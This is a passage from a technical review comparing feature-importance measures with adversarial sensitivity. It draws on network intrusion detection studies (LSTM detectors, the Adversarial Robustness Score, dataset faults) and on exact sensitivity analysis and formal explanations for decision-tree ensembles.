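"Feature dropout" approximates removal importance without training a new model for each feature. During training, each of the 15 features has a 1 in 15 chance of being dropped from each sample. A zero replaces the dropped feature, and an extra input marks this zero as a missing value. Researchers can then withhold any feature from the trained network and measure how much its accuracy falls.

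| Feature | Accuracy lost, input perturbation | Accuracy lost, feature dropout | Permitted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | 0.207 | 0.001 | none |
| Packet length | 0.165 | 0.001 | increase |
| SYN flag | 0.099 | 0 | none |
| ACK flag | 0.084 | 0.001 | none |
| Direction | 0.073 | 0.001 | none |
| Destination port | 0.071 | 0.025 | none |
| Source port | 0.060 | 0.003 | none |
| RST flag | 0.057 | 0.001 | none |
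| PSH flag | 0.056 | 0 | none |
| Interarrival time | 0.024 | 0 | increase |
| FIN flag | 0.012 | 0 | none |
| Four other flags | 0 | 0 | none |

Hartl and colleagues found it astonishing that the features behind the successful attacks were not particularly important. Interarrival time fits this description on both measures, since it ranks tenth under input perturbation and scores zero under dropout. Packet length fits it only under dropout, because it ranks second under input perturbation, where scrambling it lowers accuracy by 16.5 points.

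One reason for the disagreement is that the features overlap. A network trained without packet length can get much of the same information from the other features, just as a retrained toy classifier could use x3 in place of x1. Hartl and colleagues measured this overlap by withholding two features at once and dividing the resulting loss by the sum of the losses from withholding each one separately. The ratio was highest, at 8.5, for the RST flag and the protocol, probably because an RST flag shows that a flow uses TCP even if the protocol field is missing. Given the rounded losses of 0.001 for each feature alone, withholding both would produce a loss of about 0.017.

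The other reason is that scrambling, like any use of permutation importance, can give the network inputs unlike those in its training data. It can put TCP flags in a flow whose protocol is now UDP, which has no such flags, or produce a sequence of packet lengths that no program would send. Hartl and colleagues conclude that input perturbation vastly overestimates importance, and they recommend dropout.

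Dropout suits the design of a future detector, but an attacker faces the existing one. The dropout scores come from a different network, which was slightly less accurate even with all its features (99.43% compared with 99.65%). The existing detector relies on packet length, and an attacker can exploit that reliance, so packet length's score of 0.165 is more informative for assessing attacks than its dropout score of 0.001.

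Permutation importance does not measure adversarial sensitivity. Scrambling packet lengths makes some packets shorter and others longer, but an attacker can only make them longer. The loss of accuracy also includes harmless flows misclassified as attacks, which do not help an attacker evade detection.

Such disagreements are common in intrusion detection. Subasi and colleagues trained a linear classifier, a decision tree and a neural network on two other datasets and found that different explanation methods usually ranked different features as most influential. They conclude that importance scores have little practical use in this field and recommend alternatives such as counterfactual explanations. These identify features whose change would produce a different output, so they are much closer to measuring sensitivity.

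### Mutual information as a measure of sensitivity

Hartl and colleagues recognized that neither importance score was meant to measure sensitivity, and they proposed mutual information instead. For a feature X and a prediction Y, it is

I(X; Y) = E[ log( p(X, Y) / (p(X) · p(Y)) ) ],

where p stands for probability or probability density. It is zero if the feature's value gives no information about the prediction. With logarithms to base 2, it is one bit if the prediction would otherwise be a coin toss and the feature's value settles it.

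They give two reasons for the choice. First, an attacker is not limited to the values that occur in the data. Second, accuracy may not show how strongly a prediction depends on a feature. Suppose half of all attack packets are long and half are short. One detector flags a random half of each kind, and another flags only the long ones. Both catch 50% of the attacks, but packet length has no influence on the first detector's output and determines the second's. The mutual information between packet length and output is zero for the first detector and one bit for the second.

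The second reason is sound, but mutual information does not solve the problem that the first reason raises, because computing it requires a distribution for the feature's values. Hartl and colleagues calculate mutual information for one flow at one time step and average the results over the test set, but they do not state which distribution they use.

In the toy classifier with the score x1 + 10·x2, the measured importance of x2 depends on the values we draw it from. If we hold the other features fixed and draw x2 from its two values in the data, the prediction never changes, so the mutual information is zero. If we draw x2 uniformly between −1 and 1, the mutual information is 0.99 bits, compared with 0.81 bits for x1 over the same range. The measure therefore detects the danger only if we first specify how far an attacker can move x2.

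Even with the right range, rare values barely affect mutual information because it is an average. Suppose a packet can have 1,000 equally likely lengths, and only one of them makes an attack look harmless. The mutual information is then about 0.011 bits, compared with 1 bit if half the lengths had this effect. An attacker who can choose the length freely succeeds in both cases.

Mutual information also ignores the direction in which an attacker can change a feature. If a detector flags packets of at least 500 bytes and an attack uses 800-byte packets, an attacker who can only lengthen packets cannot evade detection. If the detector instead flags packets shorter than 500 bytes and the attack uses 200-byte packets, padding them to 500 bytes or more always evades it. With all lengths from 0 to 999 bytes equally likely, the mutual information is one bit in both cases.

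This is a practical concern for the LSTM. For Slowloris, an attack that ties up a server with many slow connections, Hartl and colleagues found that the detector scored longer interarrival times as more suspicious than shorter ones. Their attacker can change timing only by delaying packets, which would tend to make the attack easier to detect. The protocol field is also a problem because it has high mutual information with the prediction, but their attacker cannot change it.

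Mutual information therefore measures how much a prediction varies with a feature over an assumed range of values. This can help explain a detector, but it cannot replace a search for the worst permitted change. Hartl and colleagues had already done that search for the two features together.

### The Adversarial Robustness Score

They used that search to define a score for the whole detector. For each of N attack flows, the search finds the smallest distance at which a permitted change makes the flow look benign, or assigns an infinite distance if it finds no such change. The Adversarial Robustness Score (ARS) is the average of the smallest half of these distances:

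ARS = (sum of the ⌈N/2⌉ smallest distances) / ⌈N/2⌉,

where ⌈N/2⌉ is N/2 rounded up. A higher score means that an attacker has to change the flows more.

For example, suppose five flows have distances 1, 2, 3, 10 and ∞. Half of five, rounded up, is three, so the ARS is (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2. If the distances are 1, 2, ∞, ∞ and ∞, the third smallest is infinite, so the ARS is infinite.

Leaving out the larger half keeps a few extreme flows from dominating the score. Hartl and colleagues admit that the 50% threshold is arbitrary, but they argue that an attack succeeds if it can disguise most flows. This argument does not apply to an attacker who needs only one flow to get through. The second detector in the example lets 40% of attacks through after small changes, yet it scores better than a detector that requires a distance of 100 for every flow. For port scans through a firewall, the real detector's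 ARS is infinite, although up to a third of the altered flows escape detection. Hartl and colleagues suggest using the share of successful disguises to measure the threat when the score is infinite.

The ARS is also infinite if the search, which repeatedly increases κ, has not disguised enough flows after a set number of rounds, such as 100. A better search might find disguises that this one missed, or closer ones, so the ARS can overstate robustness but not understate it. The distance also sums padding and delay, so the ARS depends on their relative weights.

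### Removing features and training on altered flows

The simplest defense is to remove packet length and interarrival time from the detector's inputs. The attack then fails because its permitted changes cannot affect the detector's output. Hartl and colleagues removed the two features either from all packets or only from packets sent from attacker to victim. The second version does not stop botnets, because they control traffic in both directions.

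Accuracy per flow on CIC-IDS-2017 fell from 99.7% to 99.3%, which more than doubled the error rate. Accuracy per packet fell from 99.1% to 98% when length and timing were missing in one direction and to 96.7% when they were missing in both. These losses are the removal importance of the two features as a group. They are larger per packet because the features help most with the first packets of a flow, when the detector has little other information. The defense therefore weakens the early warning that was the reason for using an LSTM.

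The protection is complete only against the attacker they defined. For example, a program that opens a connection can normally choose its own source port, which remains an input and has the second-highest dropout score.

The second defense, adversarial training, keeps all the features. For every attack flow in the training data, Hartl and colleagues added an altered flow, also labelled as an attack. They then alternated between retraining the network and updating the altered flows to deceive it. The ARS rose as training went on, and after a few rounds the search could no longer disguise many flows in most attack categories. Accuracy was essentially unchanged after 50 rounds.

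But Hartl and colleagues tested the hardened detector only with the search method they had used to train it. They did rerun the search on each updated network instead of reusing old disguises. Still, a network can learn to block one search method, for instance by flattening the slopes that the method follows, while other disguises continue to work. The researchers had tried two other search methods on the original detector, but they report neither for the hardened one. Both had been weaker than the main method, so they would have been easy tests. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defense, would have been harder. The results show that adversarial training stopped this search, which is weaker evidence than the guarantee they got from removing the features.

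### Valid traffic and domain blindness

Altered traffic is harder to keep valid when a detector uses statistics of whole flows, because those statistics depend on one another. For example, raising the average packet length without changing the maximum can produce an average above the maximum. No real traffic could have such statistics, but a classifier will still produce an output for them.

Explanation methods face the same difficulty because they test the model on made-up inputs. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation "domain-blind" if it can depend on the model's response to inputs that break the rules of the domain. The paper considers four kinds of rule. Features must have allowed values, so a duration cannot be negative. Ordered statistics must stay in order. TCP flags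 must be zero if the protocol is not TCP. Any feature calculated from others must be consistent with them.

Under their invariance theorem, an explanation method that queries only rule-valid inputs produces the same explanation for any two models that agree on all such inputs, provided it uses the same random numbers for both. The proof takes the queries in order. The first query is the same for both models, so it gets the same answer. Each later query depends only on earlier answers, so it and its answer are also the same, and so is the final explanation. Conversely, if even one answer to an invalid query affects the explanation, two sets of answers can agree on all valid inputs and still lead to different explanations.

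For methods that use slopes, the slopes must agree as well as the outputs. Suppose an input has two features, u and v, and the rules require v to be zero. Then f(u, v) = 0 and g(u, v) = v have the same output for every valid input, but the slope in the direction of v is 0 for f and 1 for g, so a method that uses slopes can give different results for them.

This resembles the dispute over interventional and observational Shapley values, but validity is a weaker requirement than plausibility. A loan applicant can enter inconsistent numbers on a form, whereas a network attacker sends packets and the monitoring software calculates the statistics, so the average packet length cannot exceed the maximum. The attacker can still send valid traffic that looks nothing like the data. Sensitivity therefore depends on a set of inputs larger than the data but smaller than the set of all possible combinations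 of numbers. The theorem's logic also applies to exposure. If all permitted changes lead to valid inputs, two models that agree on valid inputs have the same exposure.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues built "protocol-aware" versions of four explanation methods and compared them with the standard versions on four intrusion datasets. One method, LIME, generates random variations of an input, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple model to them. The protocol-aware version samples the variations differently and repairs any that break protocol rules.

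LIME was run repeatedly on the same inputs, and the resulting lists of top features were scored for overlap from 0 (none) to 1 (identical lists). In six of the 12 combinations of dataset and classifier, standard LIME had an overlap of 1.0, while the protocol-aware version averaged 0.575. Getting the same explanation on every run therefore doesn't show that the explanation is right, since a different way of generating variations of the input gives less stable results.

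However, those six combinations started at the maximum, so they could not improve. In the other six, the overlap rose every time, from an average of 0.31 to 0.58. The protocol-aware version was therefore about equally repeatable in both groups, and the large fall occurred only in the half of the results where standard LIME was perfectly repeatable. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of invalid inputs, because the new version changes both the sampling and the repair. For instance, it draws the protocol from the training data, so it may explain a TCP flow partly using UDP flows.

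In practice, the theorem does not cover all four methods. Protocol-aware LIME and one version of SHAP repair each generated input, but the other methods control only the reference inputs or the path between inputs. El-Mahmoud and colleagues showed that domain blindness can affect an explanation, but they did not show how often it does or measure how often any of the methods makes invalid queries.

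### Repairing an attack afterwards or during the search

They also tested how requiring altered inputs to obey the rules affects attacks. They attacked a neural network with FGSM and PGD, two standard methods that follow the slope of its error. FGSM takes one step, while PGD takes several smaller ones. At a budget of 0.1, each feature could move by up to a tenth of its range. The table gives the share of correctly classified inputs that each attack caused the network to misclassify, averaged over the four datasets.

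| Attack at budget 0.1 | Success without repair | Success after repair |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 63.7% | 51.5% |
| PGD | 74.6% | 58.8% |

More than half the attacks still worked after repair. But the decrease in successful attacks does not show how much protection the rules provide, because the attack chose its changes without applying them. For example, if it increases the bytes per second without changing the total bytes or the duration, the repair recalculates the rate from those two and the change disappears. An attacker who took the rule into account would have changed the total or the duration instead. El-Mahmoud and colleagues leave such attacks, which search only within the valid set, to future work.

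In other respects, the experiment gives the attacker unrealistic freedom. The attack could change every feature, including those that the victim's computer determines, and the repair could move inputs beyond the budget. The rules also do not guarantee that any real sequence of packets would produce the repaired statistics. El-Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this, and they omit details needed to repeat the experiment exactly, such as the complete lists of rules.

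In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) trained four detectors on a corrected version of CIC-IDS-2017 and allowed attacks to change only the 42 of 82 flow features that depend at least partly on what the attacker sends and when. Zaro then checked whether the flows satisfied eight formulas that connect the features, such as bytes per second = total bytes / duration. All unaltered test flows did, but on average between 74% and 93% of altered flows broke a formula that involved a changed feature, depending on the attack and its budget.

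When Zaro recalculated the dependent features after every step of the search, the attacks did not become systematically weaker. At the largest budget, a small convolutional network detected 18.7% of the altered attacks without the recalculation and 20.7% with it, while a transformer detected 66.7% without it and 65.6% with it. Neither difference was statistically significant. The networks and permitted changes differed from those of El-Mahmoud and colleagues, so the two experiments are not conclusive, but they fit the explanation that the rules mainly hinder attacks that ignore them.

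Zaro's control test also shows that average and worst-case results can differ widely. At the largest budget, which lets a typical feature grow about fivefold, random changes left the convolutional network with a detection rate of 96.7%. Changes of the same maximum size that followed the network's slopes reduced it to 22.0% on the same flows. An evaluation that tested only random changes would therefore have found the detector almost perfectly robust. At a smaller budget, which lets a typical feature only about double, the strongest attack left the detection rate at 90.9%.

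Two detectors made of many decision trees still caught over 99% of altered attacks at the largest budget. Zaro suggests this may be because many of their decisions depend on features the attacker cannot change, such as the victim's responses, but has not verified this explanation.

Robustness to altered versions of known attacks did not mean that the detectors could recognize new kinds of attack. Zaro retrained each detector without one of six attack families and tested it on the missing family. Using the smaller budget for altered attacks and the same rate of false alarms throughout, the results were:

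| Detector | Altered known attacks detected | Unseen attack families detected, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost (also decision trees) | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 94.6% | 22.8% |

The two tree-based detectors were equally robust, but one found almost twice as many unseen attacks as the other. Exposure and other measures based on searching near known attacks cannot reveal this difference. An altered flow stays close to the attack it came from, but a new kind of attack may look completely different.

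### Faults in the benchmark datasets

The datasets behind these experiments have serious faults, some of which directly affect feature importance. Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024), in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, examined seven popular intrusion datasets and found questionable design choices in all of them. In CIC-IDS-2017, every denial-of-service attack targets the same web page, so 97% of the recorded sizes of the server's responses are within about 1% of 11,595 bytes, a size that never occurs in the harmless traffic. Flood and colleagues trained a random forest on three simple features of this traffic and matched the 99.7% accuracy of a specialized neural network. Packet size may be an important feature in these data only because the dataset's creators attacked one page.

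The time of day can become important in the same way. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a later dataset from the same institute, attacks take place within short periods. Flood and colleagues reran a published method for recognizing new types of attack without the timestamp. On password-guessing attacks, its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct, dropped from 0.87 to 0.12. The timestamp was important in this benchmark only because of when the institute's researchers had launched the attacks.

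Such faults can also make attacks on a detector look stronger than they are. In UNSW-NB15, the protocol and the "time to live", a counter that limits how many routers a packet can pass through, alone separate attacks from harmless traffic with 98% accuracy. Flood and colleagues therefore changed these features and a related timing feature to resemble harmless traffic. This simple attack deceived every model they tried. A published attack that uses the model's gradients had succeeded only 16.6% of the time when its creators transferred it to decision trees. Flood and colleagues conclude that attacks cannot be meaningfully compared by their success rates on this dataset. Hartl and colleagues left the time to live out of their detector because they expected it to cause unwanted behavior, but they kept the protocol.

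Many labels and flow records are wrong as well. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey, lists duplicated packets, incorrectly constructed flows, inconsistent timestamps and labelling errors in the two CIC datasets. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a review, adds that attacks and harmless traffic are unrealistically separated in time. Hartl and colleagues extracted their own flows from the packets, which should have avoided some of the errors in the published flow records but could not make the traffic more varied.

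Corrected versions have the same limitation. Zaro used the improved data that accompany *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022). Even so, 384,774 of about 2.1 million flows had to be removed because they were exact duplicates or had the same features as flows with a different label. Only 104 distinct web attacks remained, leaving 32 for each test.

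## Tree ensembles and the exact effect of changing one feature

Zaro's two tree-based detectors caught over 99% of altered attacks even at the largest budget, but a better search might have found alterations that Zaro's search missed. A decision tree's output changes only at known thresholds, so for some questions about trees, an exact calculation can replace the search.

### Trees, boosting and gain

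A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, each of which compares one feature with a threshold, such as "is f1 below 7?". Each result leads either to another test or to a leaf, which holds the output. A small change in the training data can produce a very different tree, which hurts accuracy, as *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) explains. Developers therefore usually combine many trees into an ensemble. A random forest trains its trees separately and averages their outputs or counts their votes. Boosting adds trees one at a time, training each new tree to correct the earlier trees' errors. For two classes, a boosted ensemble adds up the values of the leaves that an input reaches, and the sign of the sum determines the label.

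The usual importance score for a boosted ensemble, called gain importance, is a by-product of training. Each time training splits a group of examples in two, the model's error on those examples falls, and the size of that reduction is the split's gain. A feature's gain importance is the average gain of all the splits that use it.

Gain depends on how many training examples a split helps, which doesn't matter to an attacker. Suppose there are 10,000 training examples and error is measured as the sum of squares. One tree isolates 10 examples whose scores were too low by 1, while the other scores were correct. Another tree separates 5,000 examples whose scores were too low by 0.1 from 5,000 that were too high by 0.1. If the new leaves correct these errors completely, the gains are about 10 and 100. But crossing the threshold in the first tree changes the score by 1, compared with 0.2 in the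 second. An attacker who can choose the value of the first tree's feature can therefore change the score five times as much as with the second's, even though the first has a tenth of the gain.

A gain of zero is more informative, because changing a feature that no tree splits on cannot affect the output. Tree ensembles have an advantage here over the linear toy classifier, where accuracy gave no reason to prefer a weight of zero on x2 to a weight of 19. A program that splits only when the error falls would split on x2 only because of chance patterns in the training sample.

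### One tree, or one feature

*Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two trees that recommend television shows. The input has three features, f1, f2 and f3, each between 0 and 30, and the label is "yes" if the two leaf values add up to at least zero.

- Tree 1: if f1 < 10, the leaf value is 0.1 when f2 < 5 and 1.1 otherwise. If f1 ≥ 10, it is 1.2 when f3 < 10 and 1.1 otherwise.
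- Tree 2: if f2 < 3, the leaf value is −1.2 when f3 < 15 and 0.6 otherwise. If f2 ≥ 3, it is 10 when f1 < 7 and −10 otherwise.

Consider tree 2 alone and the input (6, 4, 14), which reaches the leaf with value 10. The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, with one interval for each feature. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, use this to find the smallest change that flips a single tree's label (they are a different team from the one that ran the LendingClub test). They measure a change by the largest amount that any one feature moves, so that

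r* = min over leaves with another label of ( max over features t of the distance from xₜ to the leaf's interval for t ).

Tree 2 has two "no" boxes. One requires f1 ≥ 7 and f2 ≥ 3, which is 1 away from the input. The other requires f2 < 3 and f3 < 15, which is just over 1 away. So r* is 1. The calculation visits each node of the tree once, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the tree.

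With both trees, we can still get exact answers cheaply if only one feature changes. The other features stay fixed, so the score can change only where the chosen feature crosses one of its thresholds. Those thresholds divide its range into intervals, and one evaluation in each interval covers every possible value. For the input (6, 4, 14):

| Feature | Score in each interval | Smallest flipping change |
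|---|---|---|
| f1, now 6 | below 7: 10.1; from 7 to below 10: −9.9; 10 or more: −8.9 | 1 |
| f2, now 4 | below 3: −1.1; from 3 to below 5: 10.1; 5 or more: 11.1 | just over 1 |
| f3, now 14 | 10.1 everywhere | none |

The effect of changing a feature depends on the input. At (6, 2, 14), raising f3 to 15 changes the score from −1.1 to 0.7 and flips the classification, even though changing f3 had no effect on the first input. If a feature is only allowed to vary within a certain range, we skip the intervals outside it.

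Checking every feature in this way takes one evaluation of the ensemble for each threshold, plus one for the original input. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained ensembles of up to 100 trees on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The largest ensemble had 4,597 thresholds, so fewer than 5,000 evaluations would give its exact sensitivity to changing each pixel of an image on its own.

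### Three votes that no single feature can change

Measuring the effect of changing one feature at a time can miss all of the exposure. For example, an ensemble of three trees might decide by majority vote. Tree 1 votes yes if x1 is at least 0.5, and trees 2 and 3 apply the same rule to x2 and x3. If all three features are 0.7, all three trees vote yes, and changing any one feature still leaves at least two yes votes. Each feature alone therefore has an exposure of zero at this input, but someone who controls any two can flip the result by lowering both below 0.5.

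The danger may not show up in importance scores either. If the three features are always equal in the data, any two of them determine the majority, so permutation importance and removal importance are zero for all three.

Testing pairs would solve this example, but an ensemble with more trees may require changing many features at once. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, which form 306,936 pairs and about 80 million triples, and each pixel in a group has several intervals to try. As Chen and colleagues report, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph proved in 2016 that finding the smallest joint change for a tree ensemble is NP-complete, so an efficient general method is unlikely.

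The three-vote ensemble is still easy to analyze because each tree uses only one feature, so we can choose the worst value for the classifier separately for each feature. Trees that combine features are harder to analyze because the worst value of one feature then depends on the others. Ensembles with very few trees or features are also manageable. For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, Chen and colleagues show that the analysis time grows no faster than the smaller of n^K and (2Kn)^d.

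### A certified bound for joint changes

For larger ensembles, Chen and colleagues compute a certified bound, a distance within which they can prove no change to the input flips the label. This bound may be smaller than the true r* but never larger.

They first discard every leaf whose box lies beyond the distance they want to test, then connect any two leaves from different trees whose boxes overlap. An input reaches exactly one leaf in each tree, and the boxes of those leaves must all overlap. Conversely, if every two boxes in a group overlap, then all of them share some point. So the possible outputs within the distance correspond to the sets of leaves, one from each tree, in which every leaf is connected to every other. Such a set is called a clique. If the current label is "no", it can flip only if some clique has a positive sum of leaf values.

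Listing all the cliques may take too long, but we can easily get an upper limit on their sums by adding up the highest remaining leaf value in each tree, ignoring whether the boxes overlap. If this total is negative, the label is safe. For example, let tree A give 2 if x > 0.6 and −3 otherwise, and let tree B give 2 if x ≤ 0.4 and −3 otherwise. The input is x = 0.5 and may move by up to 0.2. Both leaves with value 2 are within reach, so the upper limit is 4, which doesn't show whether the label is safe. But x cannot be both above 0.6 and at most 0.4, so the highest score within this range is 2 − 3 = −1, and the label is safe.

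Chen and colleagues tighten the bound by merging small groups of trees. Within each group, they list every combination of leaves whose regions overlap and treat each combination as a new leaf. Merging trees A and B removes the impossible combination and gives the correct maximum of −1. Repeated merging gives the exact answer for the whole ensemble, but stopping earlier still gives a valid bound.

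They compared these bounds with exact values from a slower method and with the changes found by an attack. The attack can overestimate r* because it may miss a smaller change, but it can't underestimate it. All features run from 0 to 1, and the table gives averages over test inputs.

| Data and training | Certified bound | Exact r* | Change found by attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, standard | 0.208 | 0.210 | 0.221 |
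| Breast cancer, robust | 0.399 | 0.400 | 0.404 |
| MNIST, standard | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.070 |
| MNIST, robust | 0.253 | 0.264 | 0.367 |
| Web spam, standard | 0.0005 | 0.00076 | 0.027 |
| Web spam, robust | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.048 |

The standard MNIST ensemble is fragile. The average change of 0.011 is about three of the 256 grey levels in a digital image, although the attacker may change every pixel by that much. Robust training, which chooses each split by its performance under the worst change within a set distance, raised the average to 0.264, or about 67 grey levels. Both ensembles classified unaltered images with 98.0% accuracy, but on HIGGS, a large physics dataset, robust training reduced accuracy from 76.0% to 70.9%.

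The exact MNIST values are averages over only 50 images because the exact method was slow, while the other columns use 500. On web spam, where all three columns use 500 examples, the average change found by the attack was about 36 times the exact value. Anyone who relied on that attack would have greatly overestimated the ensemble's robustness. The certified bound was about a third too low, so it underestimated robustness, which is the safer error.

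The bound also gives an upper limit on exposure. For the robust MNIST ensemble, Chen and colleagues certified that 78% of test images are classified correctly under any change of up to 0.2 per pixel. About 98% of unaltered images are classified correctly, so the exposure of all pixels together is at most about 20% for changes of that size.

### Sensitivity maps and gain maps

Chen and colleagues also calculated how far each MNIST pixel can change on its own before the prediction may change, and displayed the results as a map of the image. Some pixels could take any value without affecting the prediction. In the standard ensemble, very small changes to some other pixels could alter the prediction, while the robust ensemble had no comparably sensitive pixels.

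They list three differences between these maps and maps of gain importance:

- Gain gives one map for each model, whereas sensitivity gives a different map for each image.
- Gain is a heuristic score, whereas the sensitivity bound guarantees that the prediction will not change if the pixel stays within a certain range.
- Gain is generally non-zero for more pixels.

The third difference follows from how trees work. A pixel that can flip some image's label must appear in a split, so it must have a positive gain. But a pixel with a positive gain may appear only on branches that a particular image does not reach, or changing it alone may not be enough to flip that image's label.

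The guarantee in the second item covers changes to one pixel at a time. Chen and colleagues call a feature "unimportant" for an input if no change to it alone can alter the prediction. In the three-vote ensemble, all three features would be unimportant, even though together they determine the result. The map therefore cannot show which groups of pixels an attacker could control without being able to alter the prediction.

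### Whether a feature can flip any input

The interval method applies to one given input. A regulator might instead ask whether changing an applicant's sex, with everything else the same, could ever change a model's decision. Answering that requires a search over all inputs. Ahmad and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard even for a single feature, provided the trees can be up to three splits deep.

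*Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended the proof to trees with a single question each by turning the subset-sum problem into an ensemble. This problem asks whether some of a given set of whole numbers add up to a target. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 9 and the target is 12. For each number, one tree adds either that number or zero, depending on a yes-or-no feature. Another tree, controlled by the feature under test, adds −12.5 or −11.5. If the chosen numbers add up to 12, as 3 and 9 do, the score is −0.5 or 0.5, so changing the tested feature flips the label. With any other sum, both scores have the same sign, so the label stays the same. An efficient test for sensitivity would therefore also solve subset-sum efficiently, which nobody knows how to do.

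This applies to the hardest cases, and practical models can be easier. Varshney and colleagues' software finished within an hour on each of 1,290 single-feature tests of two-class ensembles, some with 800 trees. The earlier software by Ahmad and colleagues ran out of time on 205 of them.

A positive answer may still mean little, because the inputs found can be very unlike real data. In one MNIST example, a pair of images received the labels 3 and 8, but both were meaningless blobs. Varshney and colleagues direct the search towards inputs whose feature values are common in the data and away from regions that contain no data points. This reduced the average distance between the data and the nearest region with a flipping pair from 0.57 to 0.17. An attacker who can submit any input may still use unrealistic inputs like the blobs.

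Naik and colleagues count how many inputs are affected instead of looking for one pair. The thresholds of all features divide the input space into regions where the output is constant. Their example has two features with two thresholds each, which gives nine regions. In two of them, moving the tested feature across one threshold changes the score by more than 80, from −15 to 70 or the reverse, so the count is two out of nine. Their approximate counting method finished 1,552 of 3,194 test cases within 30 minutes each, compared with 721 for the best of three alternatives.

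They suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. But the count gives every region equal weight, however many applicants fall into it. The two regions in the example could contain nearly all real applicants or none. Exposure instead weights inputs by how often they occur.

### Formal explanations and adversarial examples

Chen and colleagues' method can also test whether fixing a set of features guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. In research on formal explanations, a set that does this is called an abductive explanation if none of its features is superfluous. Its counterpart, a contrastive explanation, is a set of features whose change alone can flip the prediction, again with none superfluous. The weak contrastive explanation in the first section may include superfluous features.

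Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a guarantor, or has no past default, or has both a job and savings. An applicant has a guarantor, a job, savings and a past default, so the lender approves her. Her guarantor alone is enough for approval, and so are her job and savings together, so the abductive explanations are {guarantor} and {job, savings}. The lender would refuse her only if she lost her guarantor and either her job or her savings, so the contrastive explanations are {guarantor, job} and {guarantor, savings}.

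Each abductive explanation shares at least one feature with each contrastive explanation. Otherwise, we could flip the prediction by changing the features in the contrastive explanation while the features that guarantee the prediction stayed fixed, which is a contradiction. Conversely, any set that shares a feature with every contrastive explanation guarantees the prediction, because the features outside the set do not contain a complete contrastive explanation, so changing them cannot flip the prediction. Abductive explanations are therefore exactly the minimal "hitting sets" of the contrastive explanations, meaning sets that contain at least one feature from each and would no longer do so if any feature were removed. Likewise, contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the abductive explanations.

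Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva established a link of this kind in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2019). *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that their result concerned explanations that hold across all inputs, and that the version for a single input came later. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces the underlying idea to Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faulty systems.

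The duality makes attacks useful for finding explanations. An abductive explanation must contain at least one of the features changed by every successful attack, so each attack narrows the candidates. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) generates batches of attacks that change only a few features, because these narrow the search fastest. Finding the smallest hitting set, meaning the smallest set that includes a feature from each attack, is NP-hard. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern solvers can find it in practice, and that using them this way is often faster than searching for the smallest explanation directly.

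Formal explanations consider all possible values of the free features, including values that nobody could produce. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) allows only changes within a given distance and shows that the duality still holds. A contrastive explanation then exists exactly when there is an adversarial example within that distance. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) instead relaxes the guarantee, requiring only that the prediction stay the same with at least a given probability. This criterion lies between a worst-case and an average-case one.

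### The logical criticism of Shapley values

In formal explanation research, a feature is relevant to a prediction if it appears in at least one abductive explanation, or equivalently in at least one contrastive explanation. Marques-Silva and Huang object that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that this can happen for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables and warns that such rankings can lead people to look at the wrong causes of a prediction.

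The lender's rule is an example. Let the output be 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and suppose each feature is present in half of all applicants, independently of the others. The observational and interventional Shapley values are then the same. For the approved applicant, they are:

| Feature | Shapley value | Relevant to the approval | Score based on guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | 27/192 | yes | 2/3 |
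| Job | 11/192 | yes | 1/6 |
| Savings | 11/192 | yes | 1/6 |
| Past default | −13/192 | no | 0 |

The past default has a larger absolute Shapley value than the job or the savings. Yet clearing the default would not change the decision by itself, and any set of changes that includes clearing it and produces a refusal would still produce one without it.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) looks for such cases in real classifiers. It checks whether any irrelevant feature has a larger absolute Shapley value than some relevant feature, and finds that this happens in several datasets. The test is strict, because a ranking fails even if only one irrelevant feature scores slightly above the lowest-scoring relevant one. The ranking was more reliable on the parity5+5 dataset, where most features were relevant and, in the case examined, the only irrelevant one scored below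 several of them.

One repair keeps the Shapley formula but changes v(S), the value of knowing the features in S. It sets v(S) to 1 if fixing those features guarantees the prediction and to 0 otherwise. An irrelevant feature then always scores zero, because adding it to a set never creates a new guarantee. The last column of the table gives these scores. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) develops scores of this kind, connecting features to formal explanations and adversarial examples.

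The reply to this criticism is that the original Shapley values correctly answer a different question. When we know nothing else about applicants, those with a past default are less likely to get a loan, so the default deserves a negative score. It makes no difference to this applicant only because her other features already guarantee approval. For someone with no guarantor and no job, clearing the default would turn a refusal into an approval. Sarpong and Commey (2026) hold that asking which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, which supports this reply.

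The reply does not make Shapley values a reliable guide to attacks. Someone who wants the lender to refuse this applicant could succeed by altering the records of her guarantor and job, but not by altering the record of her default. We can learn this from the formal account but not from the Shapley ranking.

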